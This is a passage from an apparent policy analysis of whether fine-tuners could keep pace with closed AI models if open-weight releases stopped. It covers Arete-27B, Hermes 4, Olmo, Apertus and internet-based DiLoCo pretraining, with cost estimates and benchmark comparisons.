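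Changing parents therefore required little more than another training run, and most of what Nous lost was knowledge the new parent had never learned. Nous could switch because ByteDance had published the pretrained checkpoint. Nous also had several other parents to choose from, so this case doesn't show what would happen in a shortage.

A narrow change to a model takes much less work, as Arete-27B shows. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how Nous retrained Qwen3.8-27B, a finished assistant, to stop it presenting the Chinese government's account of events as fact. Nous tested it on 803 prompts about subjects such as freedom of expression, surveillance and democracy, each with two to four facts that a good answer should state. The share of answers adopting the official account fell from 22% to 0.9%, and the average score for stating the facts rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out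 of 5.

*Nous Research Releases Arete-27B* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that this took 52.8 million tokens of supervised fine-tuning, which would cost about $216 at the Tinker prices quoted earlier. Scores on Nous's tests of general ability hardly changed. But 216 of the 803 answers still got zero for facts. *Arete-27B* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, points out that the training and test prompts were all in English. Nobody has published results for questions in Chinese.

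Someone who only wanted a model without that slant could have used Meta's Muse Glimmer without retraining anything. It is about the same size, adopted the official account in 0.5% of answers and scored 3.02 for facts. Choosing among released models with different values can replace some retraining, but that choice would also shrink if developers stopped releasing models.

Nous also needed other open models to generate training data. It trained Arete on answers from Thinking Machines' Inkling, and some of the reasoning examples for Hermes 4 came from DeepSeek-R1.

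### If no new parent appeared

Mozilla measures the open–closed lag by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In September 2026 it put the lag at 4.4 months and found that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. If open models stopped improving today, closed models would after t months handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^((4.4 + t) / 5.5)

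The lag is 4.4 + t months, and dividing it by 5.5 gives the number of doublings in that time. The first row below uses Mozilla's estimates, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

| Assumptions | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag 4.4 months, doubling every 5.5 | 1.7 | 8 | 36 |
| Lag 3.1 months | 1.5 | 7 | 30 |
| Lag 5.8 months | 2.1 | 9 | 43 |
| Lag 8.8 months | 3.0 | 14 | 62 |
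| Doubling every 4 months | 2.1 | 17 | 137 |
| Doubling every 8 months | 1.5 | 4 | 12 |

After two years, how fast closed models improve matters more than today's lag. The calculation assumes that this speed stays constant, which is far from certain. Closed developers learn from open releases, as Meta did for Muse Spark, so a freeze might slow them a little. The calculation also assumes that fine-tuners get nothing more out of the old models, which is too pessimistic.

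The lags of 3.1 and 5.8 months come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared models on one index of general ability on 3 December. It measured each open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag grew by the 29 days that passed after that. If releases stopped, every open model's lag would grow in the same way.

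These figures also suggest that if only the Chinese releases stopped, fine-tuners would lose far less than in a complete freeze. They would drop back about three months, to Ergo, and then keep pace for as long as American companies kept releasing models that good.

Other measures give longer lags. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that the best open model performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models had six or seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on LessWrong, found that they do so by almost a factor of two relative to private benchmarks, although poor hosting of the open models may explain some of that. The row for 8.8 months doubles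 Mozilla's figure to allow for this understatement.

Extending the trend in the lag between open and closed models has produced poor forecasts. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking gap on one index and predicted that it would reach zero on 3 December. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Mozilla's own numbers show open models doubling every 3.9 months, which would bring them level with closed ones in under eleven months.

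Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, in which a closed laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, and then others copy it. They find that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each successive cycle. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, expected the lag to stay at six to nine months. Both the trend and the forecast depend on somebody continuing to pretrain and release open models, so they give fine-tuners little reason to expect to keep up if releases stop.

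### Getting more out of an old parent

Hermes 4 is the most encouraging case. With reasoning training, the 405-billion-parameter version solved 81.9% of the 2024 competition problems, close to the 86.5% of DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1. When it answered without reasoning, it solved 11.4%. Fine-tuning could thus add most of a later advance to a parent model from July 2024, because the advance lay in post-training. Fine-tuners could not copy an advance this way if it depended on better pretraining data or a new model design.

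Nous achieved this partly by learning from R1, but if releases stopped, no stronger open teacher would appear. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, because a program can check the model's own answers. Nous used about a thousand such checkers to select examples for Hermes 4 and has published the software. Lambert thinks post-training now depends more on this kind of practice than on copying the strongest available model, which would help developers who have only an old base model to work with.

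The method works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter security model that Cisco made this way from an IBM model. Fine-tuners could keep an old model competitive at a few such jobs for some time, but to keep it competitive at everything they would need the computing power and expert-written tasks that closed laboratories buy.

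Continued pretraining, which means training a model further to predict large amounts of text, can add what practice can't, such as recent events or another language. It requires the pretrained checkpoint, a lot of computing and a new round of post-training. Training a 36-billion-parameter model on one trillion more tokens would cost about $470,000 at the speed Nous achieved with its 70-billion-parameter model. Doing the same with Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $5.1 million, based on the hours Nous used on that model.

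Anyone with that much money might do better to pretrain a new model. Arcee, an American company that used to post-train other developers' models, now pretrains its own. It made four in six months for $20 million, according to Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*. The largest has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token, so it is far cheaper to train and run than the Llama model that uses all 405 billion of its parameters. A long freeze in releases would probably push the better-funded fine-tuners toward pretraining too.

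Distilling from closed models seems the obvious way round a freeze, since those models would still be improving, and it can work on a small scale. FriendliAI hosts a version of Qwen3.8-27B that somebody trained with LoRA on about 21,500 examples from Claude Opus, using a single H100 chip. In Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B*, the smaller model reached 93% of its teacher's score at translating into Lao. That teacher was open, but the technique should also work with a closed model if people can collect enough of its output.

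Closed developers are trying to prevent that. Anthropic restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for building competing models. According to Zhou, it later banned editing a conversation's history, which presumably makes it harder to have Claude continue or correct a smaller model's attempts. Closed developers' terms limit distillation, so Nous avoided the legal problem by choosing an open model as Arete's teacher.

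Even with permission, distillation is an awkward way to keep developers in check. A student model trained on Claude's answers is likely to pick up some of Claude's values along with its skills, and the fine-tuner would have to train those values out. The fine-tuner would also depend on the companies it is supposed to restrain for its training data. Distillation makes more sense for a narrow skill, such as translation or debugging, than for general conversation.

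### Nearly equal, or good enough for the job

How much a freeze would matter depends on whether people will switch to a retrained model only if it is nearly as good as the best closed one. There is fairly good evidence that they will switch to a weaker one. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind at release and K3 was 95. The lag shrank by only five weeks, a smaller change than the growth in what a model three or four months behind could do.

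This is consistent with Mozilla's survey, in which 17% of the 1,411 developers who answered named poor performance as a challenge with open models and 27% named the cost of infrastructure. Lambert adds that many organisations set up an open model once, find it good enough, and never replace it.

But he also says that many people, himself included, still pay for the best closed model. A moderate gap is enough to keep them. On a test of professional work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale used for ranking chess players, which means that judges would prefer its answer about 63% of the time:

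1 / (1 + 10^(−92/400)) ≈ 0.63

A frozen model might remain good enough for years for someone who wants to discuss abortion or get help with an essay, especially if it can search the web for recent events, but it would be less adequate for longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Mozilla's example of a closed model, completes about half of twelve-hour tasks, so an open model 4.4 months behind would complete about half of seven-hour tasks. If open models stayed at seven hours, closed ones would reach about 54 hours after a year and 247 hours, or six working weeks, after two. A company that wanted to delegate a six-week project would then have no retrained model able to do it. The agent's values could matter more in such a project than in a chat, because the agent would make many judgements that nobody reviews.

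The "good enough" argument is therefore right that people who mainly want to talk to a model could still leave a closed one whose values they disliked, but it is weaker on whether the developer would care. If most of a developer's income came from long tasks that no open model could do, it could lose every customer who objected to its model's politics in conversation with little effect on its income. A freeze would probably remove the pressure on developers well before it left users without an alternative.

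## Olmo and Apertus: pretraining by a non-profit and by public universities

A freeze on corporate releases would do less harm if organisations that don't sell AI kept pretraining models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, pretrains Olmo, and a group of Swiss public institutions pretrains Apertus. Both publish their training data and code along with the weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence, so retrainers of any size can use them. Both models are much weaker than the best corporate ones, and lack of money for computing explains only part of the gap.

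### What Ai2 publishes at each stage of training

The newest large Olmo is the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, from December 2025. Ai2 made it by giving Olmo 3 three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which raised its score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 72.5% to 78.1%. This extra training followed the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues priced at $2.75 million.

The table lists what Ai2 publishes for each stage of Olmo 3 and what repeating that stage would cost at the same $2 per chip-hour.

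| Stage | Tokens | What Ai2 publishes | Cost to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 5.5 trillion | The exact data, the 9-trillion-token pool behind it, code and checkpoints | $1.95 million |
| Midtraining on mathematics, code and reasoning | Two runs of 100 billion | The same, with a 2-trillion-token pool | $74,000 |
| Training on long documents | 100 billion | The same, with a 640-billion-token pool | $49,000 |
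| Post-training | – | Datasets for each step, code and models | $440,000, including repeated runs |

The first three rows add up to about $2.1 million. The $2.3 million given earlier for pretraining also includes chips that the run didn't use in its first nine and a half days.

Outsiders can start from any point in this process with Olmo, whereas with most open models they have to start from the end. Suppose the religious school from the earlier example wants its tradition's writings to shape the model before assistant training begins. It could take the checkpoint from the end of the main pretraining stage, mix those writings into Ai2's midtraining data, and repeat midtraining for about $74,000. To follow Tice and colleagues more closely, it could repeat the last tenth of base-model training for about $210,000. Either way, it would then have to redo the later stages, but it could use Ai2's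 datasets and edit them where it disagreed. The school could also delete texts it objects to, though it would have to repeat all of pretraining to remove their influence completely.

*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Google team repeated the early stages of Olmo 3's training. The team pretrained the 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on Google's own chips, including midtraining, and matched Ai2's results on held-out tests. Google has far more computing power than most retrainers, but its result confirms that the published recipe is complete enough to follow.

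However, Olmo's base model has already picked up some of an assistant's habits, because Ai2 deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data. The post-training data came partly from other companies, as Ettinger and colleagues distilled two of their three recipes from a range of leading open and closed models. Some of those models' values may have reached Olmo along with their skills. If companies stopped releasing weights, Ai2 would have fewer good models to learn from, so Olmo is only a partial substitute for corporate releases.

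### Ai2's money and the departures of 2026

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded Ai2 in 2014. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on his instructions. In March 2026 the Seattle news site GeekWire reported, citing people familiar with the situation, that the fund was replacing Ai2's general annual funding with money for specific proposals. These people expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

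Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned that month. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, and that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi then joined Microsoft, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two senior researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led Olmo. Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo's post-training, has also left. Interconnects describes his new organisation, Trillium Labs, as a non-profit working on "the open science of frontier AI".

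The project has continued despite these losses. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead its research. In October 2026 Ai2 released new training software that can handle models of around a trillion parameters. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, calls it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. The software is for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A trillion-parameter model that used 32 billion per token would need roughly as many operations per token as Olmo 3 does, so Ai2 could train a much larger model without a proportionate increase in computing.

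That generation had not appeared by the end of November. Ai2's newest language models are five small ones, which *Introducing Olmicro* presents as a way for researchers to study how models learn using modest computing power. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, which is too small to compete with the leading closed assistants.

Most of the money for larger models comes from the OMAI project, which is meant to build open models for science. Ai2 (2025) announced $75 million for it from the US government's National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia. The project's computers came into use in May 2026. According to GeekWire, Ai2 expected the first major model about 18 months into the five-year project, which would be around February 2027.

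Donors pay for open work at Ai2, but often for a particular application. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is giving $5 million for an open climate model based on one of its weather models, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits. None of this is for a language model, though the total is about two and a half times what Olmo 3's 56 days of computing cost.

Marin, a Stanford project, also publishes its models with their data and logs its experiments in public as they run. Its base models are weaker than Olmo 3's in Ettinger and colleagues' tests. Marin and Trillium make it more likely that people outside companies will still know how to pretrain a model if Ai2 stops pretraining models, though a new team would need funding for computers.

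### Apertus and the Swiss charter

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and trained it on Alps, the centre's supercomputer in Lugano. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* gives the sizes of the first version, released in September 2025, as 8 and 70 billion parameters. According to the project's technical report, the larger one was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier, that took

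6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or nearly six times as many as Olmo 3. At Olmo's cost per operation, the run would have cost about $12 million.

CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 of Apertus on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and audio, and is better at reasoning, following instructions and using other software. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, says it builds on feedback about the first version and is not an entirely new model. The announcement gives no parameter count, training cost or test scores.

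Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* quotes early users who called the first version "unusable", but also reports more than four million downloads in a year. The canton of Ticino uses a fine-tuned copy of the smaller Apertus model to translate sensitive documents, and a news site in Basel uses Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Both jobs suit an organisation that wants to run a model on its own machines and doesn't need the strongest one.

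The developers made some choices about values before pretraining, leaving out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training and filtering out personal data and toxic text. For politically contested questions, they wrote a Swiss AI Charter, whose principles draw on values they associate with the Swiss constitution, such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. During post-training, another language model scored possible answers by how well they followed the charter, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The technical report describes a small survey of Swiss residents, most of whom agreed with the principles.

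Publishing the charter doesn't make it neutral. An answer on immigration that sets out every position and looks for common ground would please many people but annoy anyone who thinks one side is plainly right. Researchers, not elected representatives, wrote the charter, and the scoring model's biases may have affected the results. But anyone who objects to the charter can read it. The religious school could replace it with its own principles and repeat that part of the post-training with the same method. It couldn't do this with Muse Spark Open or gpt-oss, because their developers have not published the post-training data.

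### How far behind the two models are

Ettinger and colleagues compared Olmo 3.1 with other models available in 2025, including the first version of Apertus. The comparison also included K2-V2, a fully open model from a university in Abu Dhabi, and a Qwen3 model the same size as Olmo.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | Apertus, 70B | K2-V2, 70B | Qwen3, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition, 2025 | 78.1 | 0.1 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
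| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 9.7 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 26.0 | 57.7 | 37.3 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 57.5 | 27.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 70.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| Recall of less familiar facts (PopQA) | 30.9 | 33.6 | 32.2 | 30.7 |

Olmo 3.1 was about as good overall as the Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released eight months earlier, although Ai2 used only about a sixth as many training tokens. No stronger Olmo has appeared in the year since, so Olmo is now about 20 months behind corporate open-weight models of its size.

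Olmo 3.1 is at least as far behind when compared with open models of any size. In May 2025 DeepSeek's R1 could solve 86.5% of the problems in the 2024 mathematics competition, according to Nous, while Olmo 3.1 solves 80.6%, according to Ai2. By these figures, the best open model was already ahead of Olmo 3.1 on this test 19 months ago, though the two groups may have run the test differently.

The best corporate open-weight model of late 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In a podcast transcribed on radio.dk, Lambert puts it in the low 40s on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, and Amazon's Ergo at about 38. Artificial Analysis has given the Olmo 3.1 model from Ettinger and colleagues a score of 14, possibly on an earlier version. Version 5 seems to be harder than earlier versions, because Muse Spark scored 52 in April and stronger models now score lower, so Olmo would probably score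 14 or lower on version 5.

Apertus is further behind. On general knowledge, its first version scored 70.2, compared with 76.1 for Google's Gemma 2, which came out in June 2024. On an older mathematics test, Apertus scored 36.2 and Gemma 2 scored 51.5. On these two tests, Apertus is therefore about two and a half years or more behind, not counting any gains in version 1.5. Swissinfo reports that Apertus is closing the gap but still struggles to compete because of weaknesses on key tasks.

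Amazon and Alibaba have disclosed how many parameters their largest open models use for each token. The estimates below assume that both companies trained on 25 trillion tokens, as Nvidia did for Nemotron 3 Nano.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Compared with Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
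| Ergo | 55 billion | 25 trillion (assumed) | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | 95 billion | 25 trillion (assumed) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 13 |

On these assumptions, Apertus's pretraining used about three quarters as much computing as Ergo's and nearly six times as much as Olmo's. Yet Apertus did far worse than Olmo on every test in the earlier table except recall of facts, so more computing for pretraining would not have been enough to make Apertus competitive.

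Much of the difference probably comes from post-training. The first Apertus did not reason at length before answering, which matters a great deal in competition mathematics, as the results for Nous's Hermes 4 showed. Apertus is about as good as the others at recalling obscure facts, so other people might be able to turn it into a much better assistant by adding reasoning training. It is less certain that they could make it as good as Hermes 4, which was built on a stronger and much larger model.

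If skill in training matters this much, the departures from Ai2 may hurt Olmo more than a cut in its computing budget would.

### The case for public infrastructure

Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that computers for open AI should be treated as shared scientific infrastructure. It estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. Developers of closed models keep that work private, but if the data, checkpoints and failed attempts are public, each hour of computing can help many projects instead of one.

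The 82% saving is closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure. A team that copies a published recipe exactly can skip the exploration, as Google largely did, but it ends up with the same model and has to run its own experiments if it wants a better one. Companies can also use the published results, so part of the benefit goes to the developers that open models are supposed to restrain.

Governments have an advantage over the company consortium Lambert proposes because they can pay with taxes and don't need early access in return. NSF funds OMAI through a programme for infrastructure too large for an ordinary research grant but too small to be a major national facility.

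OMAI's $152 million comes to about $30 million a year. If exploration took up 82% of the work on Olmo 3, the $2.75 million paid for only the other 18%, and the whole effort used about $15 million of computing. OMAI could pay for roughly two such efforts a year if it spent all its money on computing.

Matching Qwen3.8 would cost much more. If its pretraining took 13 times as much computing as Olmo 3's, with the same share of exploratory work, the bill would be

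13 × $2.1 million ÷ 0.18 ≈ $150 million

or OMAI's whole five-year award for a single model. This leaves out staff and the reinforcement learning that now makes up a growing part of development. Lambert's estimate that relevant models are starting to cost billions may therefore be nearer the full price. A public programme would also need a new model every year or so to keep up.

A large country could afford even the higher figure. Amazon's forecast capital spending for 2026 works out at $150 million every six hours, though much of that goes on things other than AI models. No government mentioned here has yet chosen to spend on that scale. Imanol Schlag, another leader of the Apertus project, told CSCS that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The Swiss institutions want a trustworthy model that organisations can build on. That is a sensible use of public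 money, but such a model puts little pressure on a developer whose customers need the strongest one available.

### Dependence on grants and governments

Public funding could simply replace dependence on companies with dependence on grants and governments. Ai2's experience in 2026 supports part of this objection. One foundation's change of approach was enough to put Olmo's future in doubt, and the researchers who build models had reason to leave before any money ran out.

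The OMAI award held up better. Hilf said the departures did not affect existing commitments, and the new computers were running two months later. Ai2 can plan a model with more confidence under a five-year award than the members of the Nemotron Coalition can, because Nvidia alone decides whether and when to release theirs. A government can still cancel a grant or decline to renew it.

A more likely problem is that funders will keep paying but ask for different work. According to GeekWire, OMAI's models are for scientists in fields such as materials science, biology and energy. Somebody who wants an assistant with different views on abortion could still retrain one of these, because a model that can read papers and write code has most of the abilities an assistant needs. A climate model would be no use for that. If the Fund for Science and Technology moves its money towards applied projects,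 Ai2 could stay well funded and open while producing less that retrainers can use.

Governments may also care more than companies about what a model says on politics. Ai2 won the OMAI award as part of the White House's AI Action Plan, and a future administration could attach conditions to a renewal. Full openness is a good defence against such conditions. If a government insisted on removing certain history from the training data, outsiders could compare the new data with the old, restore the missing texts, and train again from an earlier checkpoint. They would have no such remedy if the government stopped funding the institute or made it keep its data private.

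Apertus would probably survive the shocks that could stop several companies at once. A fall in AI investment that made Reflection keep its next model closed would not affect the Swiss universities' budgets, and an American or Chinese ban on releases would not apply to them. OMAI is less independent, because Nvidia supplies just over half of its money. If Nvidia's profits collapsed, Nemotron and a large part of Ai2's funding could disappear together. Apertus doesn't depend on Nvidia's donations, but the Alps supercomputer uses Nvidia's chips, so the Swiss will still need to be able to buy from Nvidia when they replace the machine.

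## INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B: pretraining over the internet

Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on 1,024 chips in one cluster, and the Swiss universities used a national supercomputer. Groups without such a machine can connect smaller ones over the internet, and a few have pretrained models this way since 2024. The best of these models, Covenant-72B, is about as good as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. That is far too weak to draw users away from a current assistant. But if these training runs grew larger, fine-tuners could get new parent models without depending on one company's strategy or one government's grant.

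### Why training usually happens in one place

In the usual method, each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. From its batch, each group computes a gradient, a list of how every weight should change to reduce the prediction error. At every training step, the groups average their gradients and all make the same change, so the copies stay identical.

The gradient is as long as the list of weights, so the groups need very fast connections. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts connections between machines in a datacentre at hundreds of gigabits a second and internet connections at hundreds of megabits, about a thousand times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that each exchange for DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 8 days at a typical home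 upload speed of 60 megabits a second. The model needed some 235,000 steps, so training would last about 5,000 years.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most internet training builds on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. It lets each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. One round works as follows:

1. Every site starts from the shared weights, θ(t−1).
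2. Site i trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser, and ends with the weights θᵢ(t). It sends nothing during this time.
3. Each site sends the difference between the shared weights and its own new ones. The average over all k sites is Δ(t) = (1/k) × Σᵢ (θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t)).
4. A second, outer optimiser uses this average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

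The simplest outer optimiser subtracts the average difference, multiplied by a constant α:

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × Δ(t)

Suppose one shared weight is 1.00, and two sites finish the round with 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. With α = 1, the new shared weight is 0.93, the average of the two sites' results.

Douillard and colleagues got poor results from this simple version and chose Nesterov momentum instead, which also takes account of earlier rounds. In its standard form,

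m(t) = μ × m(t−1) + Δ(t)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − α × (Δ(t) + μ × m(t))

where m is a running total and μ is a number below 1 that makes older rounds count for less. A weight that has moved in the same direction for several rounds therefore moves further.

In the main experiment, eight sites trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged differences every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for eight groups that used the same amount of computation but exchanged gradients at every step. DiLoCo therefore did slightly better with 500 times less communication. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges raised perplexity by only 2.9% compared with waiting 50. But the largest model in the paper had 400 million parameters, and the sites in the main experiment started from a model that had already been trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary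 way.

### How much traffic this saves

A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 32 bits each, takes up 40 gigabytes. The table shows one site's traffic over 500 training steps, assuming an upload speed of 500 megabits a second. The steps themselves take about 190 minutes at the speed of INTELLECT-1, a model of this size.

| Method | Data each site uploads | Time spent uploading | Share of time spent training |
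|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 20 terabytes | 89 hours | 3% |
| One exchange after 500 steps | 40 gigabytes | 11 minutes | 95% |
| The same, with differences stored at 8 bits | 10 gigabytes | under 3 minutes | 99% |

Real exchanges move roughly twice as much data because each site also has to pass on the other sites' results, but the ratios between the rows stay the same.

Later projects compress the differences much further. As Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain, their method divides most of the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest differences in each block. Each one takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the saving is

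(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146 times

The site keeps what it didn't send and adds most of it to the next round's differences, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. Covenant's sites exchanged differences every 30 steps, which, together with the compression, reduced the data sent by a factor of about 4,400. Nous's network, Psyche, sends only whether each value it selects is positive or negative, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*. *SPICE* (2026) reports that when bandwidth is tight, sending fewer numbers to more sites works better than sending more numbers to fewer sites.

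### The main runs

The table covers four pretraining runs over the internet. The operation counts come from the compute formula used earlier. Lidin and colleagues tested the first three models in the same way on MMLU, a general-knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Duration | Operations | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 30 contributors, up to 14 machines at once | 42 days | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 |
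| Consilience (Nous, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | – | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, about 17 at once | About 80 days | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 330 contributed machines | 40 days | 2.6 × 10²² | – |

INTELLECT-1 was the first test of DiLoCo on a model of 10 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training on machines with eight H100 chips each, in up to eight datacentres on three continents. The machines trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges of updates. They spent 96% of the time training when all were in the United States and 83% when they were spread across the world. Losing one machine at a time did little harm, but when four out of twelve dropped out together,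 the team went back to a saved checkpoint.

Prime Intellect published the base model, the intermediate checkpoints and the data, so INTELLECT-1 gives retrainers about as much as Olmo does. The project still depended partly on a large developer, because the team used predictions from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in post-training.

Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. The 80 days in the table are an estimate from their figures. Each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, and the 17 participants together processed about 200 million tokens per round. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds.

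On general knowledge, Covenant-72B did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 65.6 after training on nearly twice as many tokens. It did worse on common-sense tests such as HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). Training over the internet therefore doesn't seem to have made the model much worse than ordinary training on a similar budget would have. That budget was small, however. Apertus scored 70.2 for general knowledge and Olmo 3.1 scored 86.4 in Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, though they ran the test differently. Covenant AI's post-training contained no reasoning examples, but the checkpoints are under an Apache licence, so somebody else could add reasoning training, as Nous did for Llama 3.1.

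Pluralis-8B came out in July 2026 and is much smaller than Covenant-72B, but its training ran mostly on consumer graphics cards. Machines joined the run 669 times and left it 607 times. The network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100 chips with the same computing power would have.

### Why pretrainers went back to retraining

Prime Intellect built its next two main models by further training other developers' models. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), whose full title describes the training as "globally decentralized", started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. According to its model card, INTELLECT-3 started from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained checkpoint with 106 billion parameters. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect trained it in the conventional centralised way.

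Reinforcement learning works better over the internet than pretraining does. Most of the work is producing answers for a program to score, and machines can do that separately, even with a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. More than 800 machines took part in *INTELLECT-2*, where producing answers used four times as much computing as updating the weights.

Nous Research made a similar change. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company presents Consilience as proof that training over the internet works at that scale, and announces a move "from provability to performance". It planned to run small experiments to find a better mixture of pretraining data, and to retrain ByteDance's Seed-OSS. Psyche Foundation then posted many 4-billion-parameter test models on its Hugging Face page. The retrained Seed-OSS became Hermes 4.3. Nous Research reports that 24 machines on Psyche averaged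 144,000 tokens a second, and that the model did better on a range of tests than the version Nous had trained on an ordinary cluster.

Both companies had shown they could pretrain over the internet, and both decided they would get a better model by starting from someone else's. This is sensible while good models are free to build on, but it means that internet training has so far done little to reduce dependence on the developers who release them. INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Hermes 4.3 were all built on Chinese models, so a Chinese export control on weights could cut off the successors of all three. Some of the newer research is also explicitly about retraining. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) presents a method for fine-tuning open-weight models on scattered consumer chips, with more than 40 times the throughput of uncompressed training over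 slow connections.

Prime Intellect could probably afford to pretrain again if releases stopped. It raised $130 million in July 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Intel and Dell, as Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026) reports, and says its annualised revenue is above $100 million. That revenue comes from selling computing and training tools, and most of its customers presumably want a better model for their own work, whoever released the model it was built from. Prime Intellect also isn't entirely independent of the other American releasers, since Nvidia is one of them.

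### How far internet training could grow

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train. The figure for Covenant-72B is

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

so those Claude models used at most about 210 times as much. Epoch AI's comparison, from before Covenant-72B was finished, put the largest internet runs about 1,000 times below xAI's Grok 4.

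Epoch AI found that the computing used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that used in the largest conventional runs had grown about fivefold. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. But Covenant-72B, reported sixteen months after INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024, used only eight times as much computing. That is slightly under fivefold a year, too slow to close the gap. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, though these are the two most relevant.

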